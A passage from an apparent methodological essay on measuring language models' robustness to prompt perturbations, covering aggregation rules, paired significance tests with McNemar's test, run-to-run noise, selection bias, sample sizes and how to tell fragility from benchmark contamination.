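When h is computed per question, errors spread over several questions count for more than the same number of errors on one question, although they lower accuracy equally. If a model answered the original correctly and then gets one of five variants wrong, the magnitude of h is 0.295. If it gets all five wrong, the magnitude is 1. Five errors spread over five questions therefore add up to about 1.48. Averaging h over questions also gives a different result from computing h from the two overall accuracies. Llama2-Chat fell from 81% to 78% on the abuse test. Its average over questions was −0.07, which counts as a small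 effect, while the two accuracies give about −0.02, which is too small to count as one. A study that reports h should state which calculation it used.

### Scores that mix accuracy with robustness

Some researchers fold clean accuracy into the robustness score itself. Moured, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CHAOS*, tested models on questions about charts after damaging the picture or the question. For each of three strengths of damage they compute

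R = 1 − (1 − P) / ((P / C)² + 1 / C)

and then average the three values. They argue that equal falls should not count equally when clean accuracy differs. A model that falls from 80% to 70% gets 0.85, while one that falls from 60% to 50% gets 0.79, about the same as one that falls from 40% to 33%.

The formula does not behave as Moured and colleagues describe. They say that a model that loses no accuracy scores 1 and one that fails completely scores 0. But a model whose accuracy stays at 80% scores 0.91, and one whose accuracy falls from 40% to zero scores 0.60. The formula does not look like a misprint, since it reproduces the published score for the model LLaVA-OneVision.

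R also increases with accuracy itself. When the researchers altered the questions, InternVL2 lost more points than GPT-4o at every strength, and at the highest strength it lost 16 points while GPT-4o lost 11. InternVL2 still had the higher robustness score (86.0 against 83.1 out of 100) because it was more accurate throughout. That may be a good reason to choose InternVL2, but it isn't evidence that typos affect it less.

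*Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) combines three measures into a "risk" score, using weights chosen by hand: 0.8 for change in meaning, 0.1 for the absolute value of the relative drop, and 0.1 for the amount of rewording in the output. Because of the absolute value, a 10% improvement raises the score as much as a 10% fall. Anyone who uses a combined score like this should also publish its components.

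### Averages, worst cases and votes

The rule for combining perturbations can matter even more than the scale. Suppose that a model answers five questions in their clean form and under three perturbations:

| Question | Clean | Typos | Extra spaces | Paraphrase | Right in all four | Right in most of the three perturbed versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
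| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% | 20% | 100% |

The same twenty answers give four different drops:

- **Average over perturbations:** 80 − 73.3 = +6.7 points.
- **Worst perturbation:** 80 − 60 = +20 points, from the paraphrase.
- **Worst-case accuracy:** 80 − 20 = +60 points, because the model got only question 4 right in every version.
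- **Majority vote:** 80 − 100 = −20 points.

The average estimates how much accuracy users would lose if the perturbations were equally common. If a researcher knows how common each one is, weighting the average by frequency is better. Averaging can hide losses, though. On GSM8K in *Brittlebench*, Llama-3.3-70B lost 3.2 points to word-level changes such as misspellings and 4.5 to padding, but gained 11.8 when the prompt included additions such as a persona. The average over the three groups is a gain of 1.4 points.

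The perturbation that causes the largest drop shows what to fix first. Worst-case accuracy is much stricter than accuracy under that one perturbation, because it counts a question as correct only if the model answers every version correctly, and different questions can fail under different perturbations. It can only fall or stay the same as researchers add versions. If a model has an independent 90% chance of answering each version correctly, it answers all ten versions of a question correctly only about 35% of the time. Worst-case figures are therefore comparable only between studies that tried the same versions.

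In Faghih and colleagues' results, the sign of the change can depend on whether scores are averaged over all wordings or answers are chosen by majority vote. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 80.6% on the original wording, 77.3% on average (a loss of 3.3 points) and 82.1% by majority vote (a gain of 1.5). On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-0.6B gained 0.9 points on average but lost 1.5 by vote.

Taking a majority vote across wordings moves the chance of a correct answer towards 0% or 100%. If a model has an 80% chance of being right on each of nine wordings, and its errors are independent, the majority will be right 98% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority will be right only 27% of the time. Voting therefore helps on questions that the model usually gets right and hurts on the rest. Accuracy after voting describes a system that asks every question several times, but most users ask once, so the average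 accuracy across wordings is a better guide to what they will see.

Faghih and colleagues include the original wording in both their average and their vote, which pulls the average drop towards zero. For example, if every question had nine paraphrases, an average drop of 3.3 points over all ten wordings would mean an average drop of about 3.7 points on the paraphrases alone.

Researchers can also apply several perturbations to the same prompt, since someone who misspells words may also leave stray spaces. *Brittlebench* tried pairs of perturbations on Qwen3-8B with MMLU questions. Some pairs lowered accuracy by about 45 points, far more than any single perturbation, and the order of the perturbations affected the drop. Adding the separate drops therefore predicts the combined drop poorly.

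### Taking the largest drop in each group

In its main results, *Brittlebench* applies the worst-perturbation rule to eight models on six multiple-choice tests (MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA). It reports the drop from the clean score to the lowest score in each of its four groups of perturbations. The table gives these drops in points, for prompts without worked examples.

| Model | Clean score | Word-level changes | Padding | Additions to the prompt | Paraphrases |
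| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

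Word-level changes lowered every model's accuracy by between 6 and 10 points. The effect of padding varied far more. Most of the large drops from padding came from adding quotation marks, by default five at each end of the prompt. They lowered Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy to 21.9%, probably below chance, so many of its replies may have contained no readable answer. Paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and *Brittlebench* suggests that a model's rewording may make questions easier by standardising the language.

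All three kinds of paraphrase improved Llama 3.1-8B's score, by 1.8 to 3.2 points. The reported drop is still about zero, because the rule takes only the largest drop and ignores gains. *Brittlebench* therefore also gives the range between the best and worst scores, which is 3.2 points here.

Taking the largest drop also favours groups with fewer perturbations. The word-level group has six and the others have three each, so it has twice as many chances to produce a bad result. Using the largest drop instead of the average can also change which model looks worse. Claude Opus 4.5's largest word-level drop is smaller than Qwen3-32B's (6.5 against 7.5), but its average drop over the six word-level perturbations is larger (3.2 against 2.5), because Qwen3-32B lost almost all its points to typos and deleted function words.

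The drop also depends on the prompt. When the prompt included worked examples, Qwen3-32B's drop from typos grew from 7.5 to 18.3 points, and Qwen3-8B's drop from quotation marks grew from 16.5 to 27.3 points.

### Changes in ranking

People often use test scores to choose between models, and a drop then matters mainly if it changes the models' ranking. *Brittlebench* ranked its six open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) on each test before and after each perturbation, and the ranking changed in 63% of cases. This figure counts any change, however small. Six models form fifteen pairs, so if each pair had an independent 1-in-16 chance of swapping, the ranking would change about 62% of the time.

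Rank correlation measures how much the order of the models changed. It is 1 when two orders are identical and 0.94 when two neighbours among six models swap places. Without worked examples, the average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typos, 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks.

A large drop need not change the ranking much. In Kostić and colleagues' tests of 23 models, synonyms lowered MMLU scores by 7.7 points but hardly changed the ranking (Kendall's τ = 0.98), because most of the stronger models fell by similar amounts. On SQuAD, new syntax lowered exact match less than synonyms did but changed the ranking more (τ = 0.87 against 0.93). GPT-OSS-120b, for example, rose from 14th to 9th.

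### Comparing a model before and after a change

D is especially misleading as a target for improvement because it can fall while the model gets worse on both sets. Suppose a model scores 90% on the clean set and 80% on the perturbed set, and after new training it scores 78% and 76%. D has fallen from 10 points to 2, but the model now gets 120 more of every 1,000 clean questions wrong and 40 more of every 1,000 perturbed ones.

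Changing the scale does not help. The relative drop falls from 11.1% to 2.6%, the ratio of error rates from 2.00 to 1.09, and the difference in log-odds from 0.81 to 0.11. All three appear to improve because they compare the perturbed score with a clean score that has itself fallen. The only protection is to report both the clean and perturbed accuracies every time, which also lets readers calculate any scale the study left out.

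*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) turns this into a rule that a useful intervention should make both effective robustness and relative robustness positive. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model's accuracy on the shifted test exceeds what is typical for models with the same standard accuracy. Relative robustness, which is unrelated to the relative drop, is the amount by which the intervention raised accuracy on the shifted test. If models with 78% clean accuracy typically score 68% on the perturbed set, the example above has an effective robustness of +8 points but a relative robustness of −4, so it fails the rule. Few image classifiers in the study met both conditions.

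Drops are easier to compare when the clean scores match. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) uses relative drops to compare ways of protecting models from altered instructions, after noting that these methods have a negligible effect on accuracy with clean instructions. A smaller relative drop therefore means a higher perturbed score.

*Brittlebench* tested Claude Opus 4.5 with typos, deleted function words and extra spaces, both with and without having it write out its reasoning before answering. The scores exclude questions for which a program could not extract an answer, so they are higher than in the table above. Writing out the reasoning raised clean accuracy from 92.00% to 93.02% and perturbed accuracy from 89.21% to 90.64%, and D fell from 2.79 to 2.38 points. But the perturbations multiplied the model's errors by 1.35 without the reasoning and by 1.34 with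 it, so by this measure its sensitivity to them barely changed.

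## Telling a real change from chance

A D of one point on 1,000 questions means ten fewer right answers. The alteration may have caused the drop, but a model can also get ten fewer right when it is rerun on the same questions. Whether ten is a lot depends on how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, which the two accuracies don't show.

### The paired table

Each question falls into one of four cells:

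| | Perturbed: right | Perturbed: wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Clean: right** | a | b (losses) |
| **Clean: wrong** | c (gains) | d |

With n questions, clean accuracy is (a + b)/n and perturbed accuracy is (a + c)/n. Subtracting one from the other removes a:

D = (b − c)/n

In the ten-question test near the start, a is 5, b is 3, c is 1 and d is 1, so D is 2/10, or 20 points.

The standard error of D measures how much D would typically vary if the researcher repeated the test with other questions of the same kind. Each loss counts as +1, each gain as −1 and every other question as 0. The average of the squares is (b + c)/n. Subtracting the square of the average, D², gives the variance for one question. Dividing that by n and taking the square root gives

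SE(D) = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

An approximate 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below D to 1.96 above it. Here are two models that each lose one point on 1,000 questions:

| | Losses (b) | Gains (c) | D | Standard error | 95% interval | Exact p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 40 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.84 | −0.6 to 2.6 | 0.28 |
| Model B | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.002 |

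The last column comes from McNemar's test, which uses only the flips. If the alteration has no effect on accuracy, a flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The p-value is then the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Ten tosses all land the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002, so chance is a poor explanation for model B's drop. With 70 tosses, a 40 to 30 split or one at least that uneven happens 28% of the time.

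When many answers flip, a shortcut is to check whether (b − c)/√(b + c) is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which means p is below 0.05. Wang (2025) shows in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that this shortcut, the paired standard error and the bootstrap (recomputing D on many random resamples of the questions) give nearly the same answer. Kostić and colleagues used McNemar's test on 1,000 SQuAD questions. New syntax lowered the accuracy of both Mistral-Large and Llama-3.2-3B by 1.8 points, but only Mistral-Large's drop was significant at the 5% level, because Llama's answers flipped more often.

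The exact test is somewhat too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a 5% threshold, the exact test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 3.7%, so it misses real effects that a better test would find. The paper recommends the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. The mid-p version's false-alarm rate never exceeded 5%, while the shortcut's did in 29% of the scenarios, though never by much. In one of the paper's medical examples, 16 patients changed one way and 6 the other, giving an exact p of 0.053 and a mid-p of 0.035. Because the versions can give p-values on opposite sides of 0.05, a researcher should choose one before seeing the results.

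### Why the pairing matters

Treating the paired sets as independent samples gives a much larger standard error. If accuracy falls from 80% to 79% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.8 points and the interval for the drop runs from −2.5 to 4.5 points, for both model A and model B. For model B, that standard error is nearly six times too large. Independent samples would need about 33,000 questions in each set to match the precision of model B's paired estimate.

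The interval for independent samples is wider because its standard error has to allow for one set of questions happening to be easier than the other. Paired sets contain the same hard questions, so their difficulty cancels. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that pairing lowers the variance of a difference by twice the covariance of the two sets of scores, divided by n. Miller was comparing two models, which agree only partly on which questions are hard. One model's scores on two versions of the same questions should usually agree more. If a paper gives two accuracies but not b and c, readers can compute only the wider interval.

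### Flips without any perturbation

A model can give different answers to the same question. At any temperature above zero, it picks each token (a word or part of one) by a weighted random draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. At zero it should always pick the most probable token, but in practice identical prompts can still produce different answers.

*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) lists several reasons why a model that runs on a cloud service can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order gives a slightly different sum. The service may also send the same prompt to different hardware. One changed token early in a long answer can then alter everything after it. The calculation can also depend on which other users' requests are in the same batch. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites this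 as a primary reason that services seem random to their users. Some software avoids the problem, but it is slower.

Small numerical differences change a model's answer mainly when two choices are almost equally likely. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that at temperature zero, answers vary only on a handful of such items. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities vary negligibly near 0 or 1 but significantly between 0.2 and 0.8. If a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly, the probability that exactly one of two runs is correct is 2p(1 − p), which is 9.5% when p is 95% and 50% when p is 50%. The average of 2p(1 − p) over all the test's questions is the noise floor, the flip rate expected from chance alone.

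In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran four models twice with identical settings, at temperature zero, on paraphrases of 902 GSM8K questions. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed, about evenly in both directions. In a separate rerun of three models on 200 questions from each test, 0.2% to 4.9% of outcomes changed, while answers to different wordings differed in correctness in up to 16.4% of cases. At a temperature of 0.7, Qwen-3 8B's results on TruthfulQA differed for 6.6% of repeated answers and 17.2% of answers to different wordings. Rewording therefore has its own effect, but over a third of the changes in that last comparison would have appeared without it.

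At a flip rate of 2.2%, two runs of the same 1,000 questions would produce about 22 flips, and D would fall between −0.9 and +0.9 points 95% of the time. At a flip rate of 6.6%, the range is ±1.6 points. A result like model B's, with only ten flips in total, is therefore possible only in a very repeatable setup.

### Controls and repeated sampling

The researcher also uses the unaltered copy of the clean set to estimate the noise floor, which is the flip rate in the same two-by-two table filled in for the two clean runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, on two samples from one model.

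McNemar's test allows for random flips that affect each question separately, because b and c include them, but not for shifts that affect a whole run, such as an update to the software that runs the model. Faghih and colleagues left LLaMA-3.1 8B out of their rerun because its original answers came from a different software version. Mixing clean and perturbed questions in random order within one run spreads most such shifts over both sets.

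Asking each question several times reduces the random part. If the model answers each version of each question K times, and the researcher averages the scores for each version, Miller's formula for the variance of a paired difference becomes

SE(D)² = (ω² + (σ²(clean) + σ²(perturbed)) / K) / n

Here ω² measures how much the true effect of the alteration differs from question to question, and the two σ² terms are the average run-to-run variances. A completely harmless alteration has an ω² of zero. If all of model A's 70 flips were noise, ten answers per version would cut its standard error from 0.84 to 0.26 points. Once the σ² terms divided by K are small compared with ω², more answers per version barely reduce the standard error, so reducing it further takes more questions.

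Wang compared pairs of models and found that run-to-run noise was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models at about 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if the researcher doesn't pair their results by question. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

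The standard error must be calculated from the n question averages, because treating 1,000 questions with ten answers each as 10,000 independent results would make it too small.

Some studies measure run-to-run noise by the spread of total accuracy over several runs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) does this over 12 hardware and software configurations. This method is reasonable for catching shifts that affect a whole run but poor for measuring random flips. In Wang's example of 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from the totals has about 500 times the variance of an estimate from the individual questions.

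Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to avoid repeated runs, unless the study is about temperature zero. If the chance of a right answer on a true-or-false test is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, temperature zero turns each chance into 0 or 1 and triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. It also distorts the measured effect of an alteration. A drop in the chance of a right answer from 51% to 49% turns a right answer into a wrong one, while a drop from 95% to 55% leaves the answer unchanged.

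### Selecting questions by their clean result

Testing robustness only on questions that the model answered correctly in a single clean run creates a drop in accuracy even when the perturbation has no effect. This selection may seem sensible because accuracy can't fall on questions the model already gets wrong.

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and altering the questions doesn't change that chance. The model gets about 800 right in the clean run. The researcher keeps those 800, alters them and runs the model on them again, and it gets about 640 right. Clean accuracy on the kept questions is 100% because the researcher kept only the ones the model got right, perturbed accuracy is about 80%, and D is about +20 points.

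Keeping only the failed questions has the opposite effect. The model gets about 160 of the 200 failed questions right on the second attempt, so accuracy rises from 0% to 80%, and D is −80 points. D cannot be positive here because accuracy cannot fall below 0%. A study that claims rewording "rescues" failed questions needs a control in which the model retries the original wording.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A correct answer the first time is partly due to luck, which does not carry over to the next run. McNemar's test does not correct for this, because selecting only questions that were answered correctly the first time leaves the table's cell for gains empty. With 160 losses and no possible gains, the p-value is practically zero.

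The size of the error depends on how repeatable the answers are. Faghih and colleagues derive the probability that a success repeats under a new wording as the average of p² divided by the average of p, where p is the chance of success on a question. The same calculation applies to repeated runs. This probability is 80% if p is 80% on every question, and 85% if p is 100% on half the questions and 60% on the other half. If p is either 0% or 100% on each question, successes always repeat and the error disappears.

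Even when an alteration is harmless, scoring only the items the model answered correctly on the clean run produces a false drop in accuracy, equal to half the noise-floor flip rate divided by clean accuracy. Scoring only the items it got wrong produces a false gain, equal to half the flip rate divided by the clean error rate. With a noise floor of 2.2% and a clean accuracy of 94%, the false drop is about 1.2 points and the false gain is about 18.

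Published figures can include some of this effect. Faghih and colleagues report that, of the GSM8K questions the median model failed in the original wording, it answered 28% correctly under most of the wordings tried. Of the questions it answered correctly in the original wording, it failed 18% under at least one other. Some of the changes in both directions would probably have occurred if the model had answered the original wording again.

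The safest course is to keep every question. If the study must select questions, the researcher can use one clean run to select them and a fresh clean run to measure. In the example above, the fresh run would give about 80% on the 800 kept questions, and D would be close to zero. In a supplementary analysis in *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) similarly used some of the answers to find the worst-hit tenth of questions and separate answers to measure the change. Requiring several clean successes before keeping a question helps only if questions differ in difficulty. If the model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, it still has an 80% chance on the questions it has already answered correctly five times.

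### How many questions a test needs

Miller's sample-size formula also works for D. With one answer per version, let f be the expected flip rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of D at the 5% level, a researcher needs about

n = 7.85 × (f − D²) / D²

questions, with f and D as fractions.

| Flip rate | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
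| 5% | 3,900 | 970 | 150 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 2,000 | 310 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 620 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. A small pilot run gives the best estimate of f. Without one, f can be estimated with Wang's rule of thumb for two different models, accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which gives 16% at 80% accuracy. This is probably somewhat high for a single model and a mild alteration.

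In an example, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes about 969 questions, and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. But the example's assumptions give a variance of 1/12, not the 1/9 Miller uses, and correcting this lowers the number to about 730. With either variance, detecting a one-point drop takes nine times as many questions.

These numbers are valid only if the questions are independent. SQuAD has several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage may get them all wrong. On DROP, another reading test with grouped questions, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 after accounting for the grouping and 0.44 without doing so.

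Paraphrases of one question also form a group. A test with 100 questions and ten paraphrases of each has 1,000 altered items but only 100 independent questions. The bootstrap should therefore resample questions with all their versions, as Ackerman and colleagues and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* do. Qiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) resampled whole pictures in *TIVS*, which had 192 questions about 32 pictures. Shuffling the order of a model's image data gave a D of only 0.17 points, but the interval ran from −3.30 to 3.47. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, calculates grouped standard errors and sample sizes from question-level results.

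### Testing many perturbations at once

If a researcher tried all 68 perturbations in the *perturber* catalogue on a model that none of them affected, a 5% threshold would still flag three or four on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The threshold becomes 0.0007, so model B's ten losses without a gain (p ≈ 0.002) no longer pass. Model B would need twelve losses without a gain. Alternatively, Cochran's Q test checks in a single step whether accuracy differs among any of the versions.

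These comparisons usually share one clean run, so any chance error in its score affects all of them. If the clean run happened to score a point too high, every perturbation would appear to lower accuracy by an extra point. Extra clean runs are therefore more useful than extra runs of any single perturbation.

Reporting only the largest drop biases the result upward. Suppose six perturbations are harmless and each D has a standard error of 0.84 points from run-to-run noise. The largest of the six drops will still average about 0.7 points. Rerunning the worst perturbation and comparing it with a new clean run gives an estimate without this bias.

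### Few flips and scores near 100%

The interval of ±1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show how this interval fails on small tests. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval contains only 100%, which wrongly implies that the model is certain to be perfect. If it misses one, the interval extends past 100%. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

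For a single accuracy, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all accuracies as equally likely. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%. For paired comparisons, they recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing, because the usual and bootstrap intervals were both too narrow on small tests.

A large test set does not solve the problem for D, because significance depends on the number of flips. Suppose a model on 1,000 questions has four losses and no gains. The usual interval runs from 0.01 to 0.79 points, which excludes zero, and the approximate version of McNemar's test gives a p of 0.046. But if losses and gains were equally likely, all four flips would go the same way one time in eight, so the exact p is 0.125. Even the mid-p is 0.06. With fewer than six flips, the exact test cannot reach 0.05, however many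 questions there are.

With no flips, the standard error is zero, the shortcut is undefined and the bootstrap returns zero every time. The rule of three still gives a limit. If an event did not occur in n independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time. No flips in 1,000 questions therefore means a true flip rate below about 0.3%. D cannot exceed the flip rate in either direction, so the true D is within about 0.3 points of zero. With no flips in only 100 questions, the true D could be up to about 3 points above or below zero.

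## Reading a positive or a negative value

Even when chance is unlikely to explain D, the sign of D doesn't show whether the cause lies in the model, the altered questions or the original ones.

### Fragile or memorised?

A positive D can come from contamination as well as fragility. Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions, which can happen because published questions are often on the internet. A contaminated model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Its clean score is then too high, and rewording the questions brings the score back down.

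A model might score 90% on the clean set and 82% on the reworded one. If the model is fragile, 90% is a fair estimate of its accuracy for users who word their questions like those in the clean set. If it memorised the test, 82% is closer to its accuracy on new questions, even when they are worded that way.

Some researchers take the drop as a sign of memorisation. *SPENCE* (2026), which tests models that turn plain-English questions into database queries, ranks paraphrases by how much their sentence structure differs from the original. It found that accuracy fell as the difference grew, and calls this a possible sign of contamination. *LastingBench* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from drops on reworded questions. But a fragile model that had never seen the questions could also do worse as the wording became less familiar.

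Faghih and colleagues object that rewording also corrects wrong answers. Their figures for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K imply that under most wordings, 17 right answers became wrong and 13 wrong answers became right. Memorising the published wording cannot explain the 13 gains, though it could explain many of the 17 losses. A model can also be both fragile and contaminated. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that sensitivity to surface changes correlates with contamination level.

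### Using fresh questions

A model cannot have memorised questions that people wrote after its training or kept private. If fresh questions are as hard as the published ones, four scores can separate the two explanations. Here are some invented examples:

| Model | Published, original wording | Published, reworded | Fresh, original wording | Fresh, reworded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fragile | 90 | 82 | 90 | 82 |
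| Memorised the published wording | 90 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| Some of each | 90 | 82 | 86 | 82 |
| Memorised, and recognises some reworded questions | 90 | 86 | 82 | 82 |

The drop on fresh questions measures only fragility. The gap between published and fresh questions, both in their original wording, measures how much memorisation raised the clean score. In the last row that gap is 8 points but D is 4, because the model still recognises some questions after they are reworded. D can therefore understate memorisation, and it can also be mistaken for fragility.

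The hard part is making the new problems as difficult as the originals. GSM1k is a set of 1,000 new arithmetic problems that imitate GSM8K, with a similar human success rate, number of steps and size of answer. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading model families showed little or no gap. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's examples tended to have larger gaps, but the relationship was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36).

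*Excess Separability* points out that such a gap could also mean that GSM1k is harder in some unmatched way, or that models have adapted to GSM8K's style without memorising its problems. It suggests first checking whether a problem's incidental features predict which set it came from. If they predict this no better than chance, the matching probably worked for those features.

New exam papers are an easier source of fresh questions. *INS-ActBench* (2026), a test of actuarial knowledge, compares questions from the May 2026 exams with older ones. But one year's exam may be harder than another's, and the new questions make up only about 4.9% of the set.

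### Contaminating models on purpose

A test for memorisation is easier to judge when the researchers know which models have memorised the questions. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained two vision-language models on the questions of MMStar, a multiple-choice test about pictures. They then made new items by choosing a different answer to each question and generating a picture to fit it. In an example from another test, they changed the speed limit on a road sign. Because the correct answer changes, these items are new questions rather than meaning-preserving perturbations.

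The table shows accuracy before this training and after one or three passes through the test.

| Model | Original items | New items | Original minus new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, before | 62.0 | 78.2 | −16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, one pass | 89.9 | 60.4 | +29.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, three passes | 99.0 | 56.0 | +43.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, before | 37.8 | 69.3 | −31.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, one pass | 41.8 | 33.3 | +8.5 |
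| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, three passes | 50.7 | 37.0 | +13.7 |

Park and colleagues used two training methods to make twelve contaminated versions. All twelve scored 7 to 43 points lower on the new items, while both untouched models scored higher on them.

The untouched models' gains also show that the new items were much easier. One likely reason is that the instructions for each picture emphasised the features that pointed to the new answer. The researchers also discarded items without a clear answer. Easier new items make a positive difference stronger evidence of memorisation, but they can hide mild contamination. If memorisation had raised Qwen2-VL-7B's original score by 10 points without affecting its score on the new items, the difference would still have been about −6.

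The difference depends on the scores on both the original and the new items, so its size does not measure how much memorisation inflated the original score. For Qwen2-VL-7B, three training passes raised the difference by 59 points, from −16 to +43. The score on the original items rose by 37 points and the score on the new items fell by 22, so the training also made the model worse at questions it had not seen. Separating these effects requires an uncontaminated version of the same model, which outsiders rarely have.

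### Checking what the model remembers

Another approach is to test directly whether the model remembers the questions. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models scored on average 7.4 points higher on multiple-choice medical questions that they could reconstruct than on those they could not. Part of that gap may arise because questions about well-known facts are easier both to reconstruct and to answer. Memory did not explain why larger models did better than smaller ones from the same company, because the larger model was less able than usual to reconstruct the questions that only it answered correctly.

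In *REVERSEMATH*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reversed mathematics problems by giving models the original answer and asking for one of the numbers in the original problem. Models responded with the original answer in 2.9% of cases on MATH-500, which dates from 2021, but in 0.2% on AgentCoMa, from 2026. The difference may reflect memorisation of the older test, but models could also have copied the answer from the reversed problem. Zhao and colleagues call their evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

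### Negative values: easier questions, hints and formats

When D is negative, the alteration may have improved the questions, for example by correcting the grammar or removing an ambiguity. One check is to have people answer both versions. Another is to see whether unrelated models also gain accuracy on the same questions.

Zhao and colleagues used similar reasoning for drops in accuracy. They found that models from the same family failed on many of the same reversed problems, while models from different families shared fewer failures. If the reversed problems had simply been harder, unrelated models should have failed on more of the same ones. By the same logic, gains shared by unrelated models suggest that the questions became easier.

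The alteration may also have added a hint. A paraphrase might mention the answer or make one of the options stand out. Zhao and colleagues had the model that wrote the reversed problems also try to solve them, and rejected any that revealed the answer or made it trivial to work out. A simpler check for paraphrases is to search for words from the reference answer that appear only in the new version. On a reading test, if the model answers the reworded questions better than the originals when the passage is removed, the rewording probably contains a hint.

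The model may instead have given the same answers in a format that the scorer accepts more often. In that case, exact-match accuracy rises but a fixed grader's verdicts do not change. Very short answers leave little room for variation. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) added one word to each question and limited replies to one token. A polite word such as "please" raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 11.1% to 11.8%, but the change was not significant. When the models could answer freely, the effects of added words were smaller and mostly not significant.

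### Paraphrases written by a model

In *Brittlebench*, GPT-4o's paraphrases barely lowered most models' scores and sometimes raised them. The rewording may have made the questions easier, either because it standardised the language or because models do better with text written by a model. Alternatively, models may be more robust to free rewording than to typos or padding.

GPT-5's 5.7-point drop fits poorly with the idea that models do better with model-written text, because GPT-4o comes from the same company and should write in a style familiar to GPT-5.

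Model-written paraphrases can also lower scores. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. They tested 34 models and found that scores fell significantly.

For comparison, Ackerman and colleagues found that hand-written paraphrases of questions about public figures, books and countries lowered Llama3-Instruct 70B's accuracy from 37% to 34%. Since *Brittlebench* used different questions and models, this doesn't show that the difference comes from who wrote the paraphrases. A direct test would have people and a model paraphrase the same questions. If only the model's versions raise the score, the model's style probably makes the questions easier.

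### Training on perturbed data

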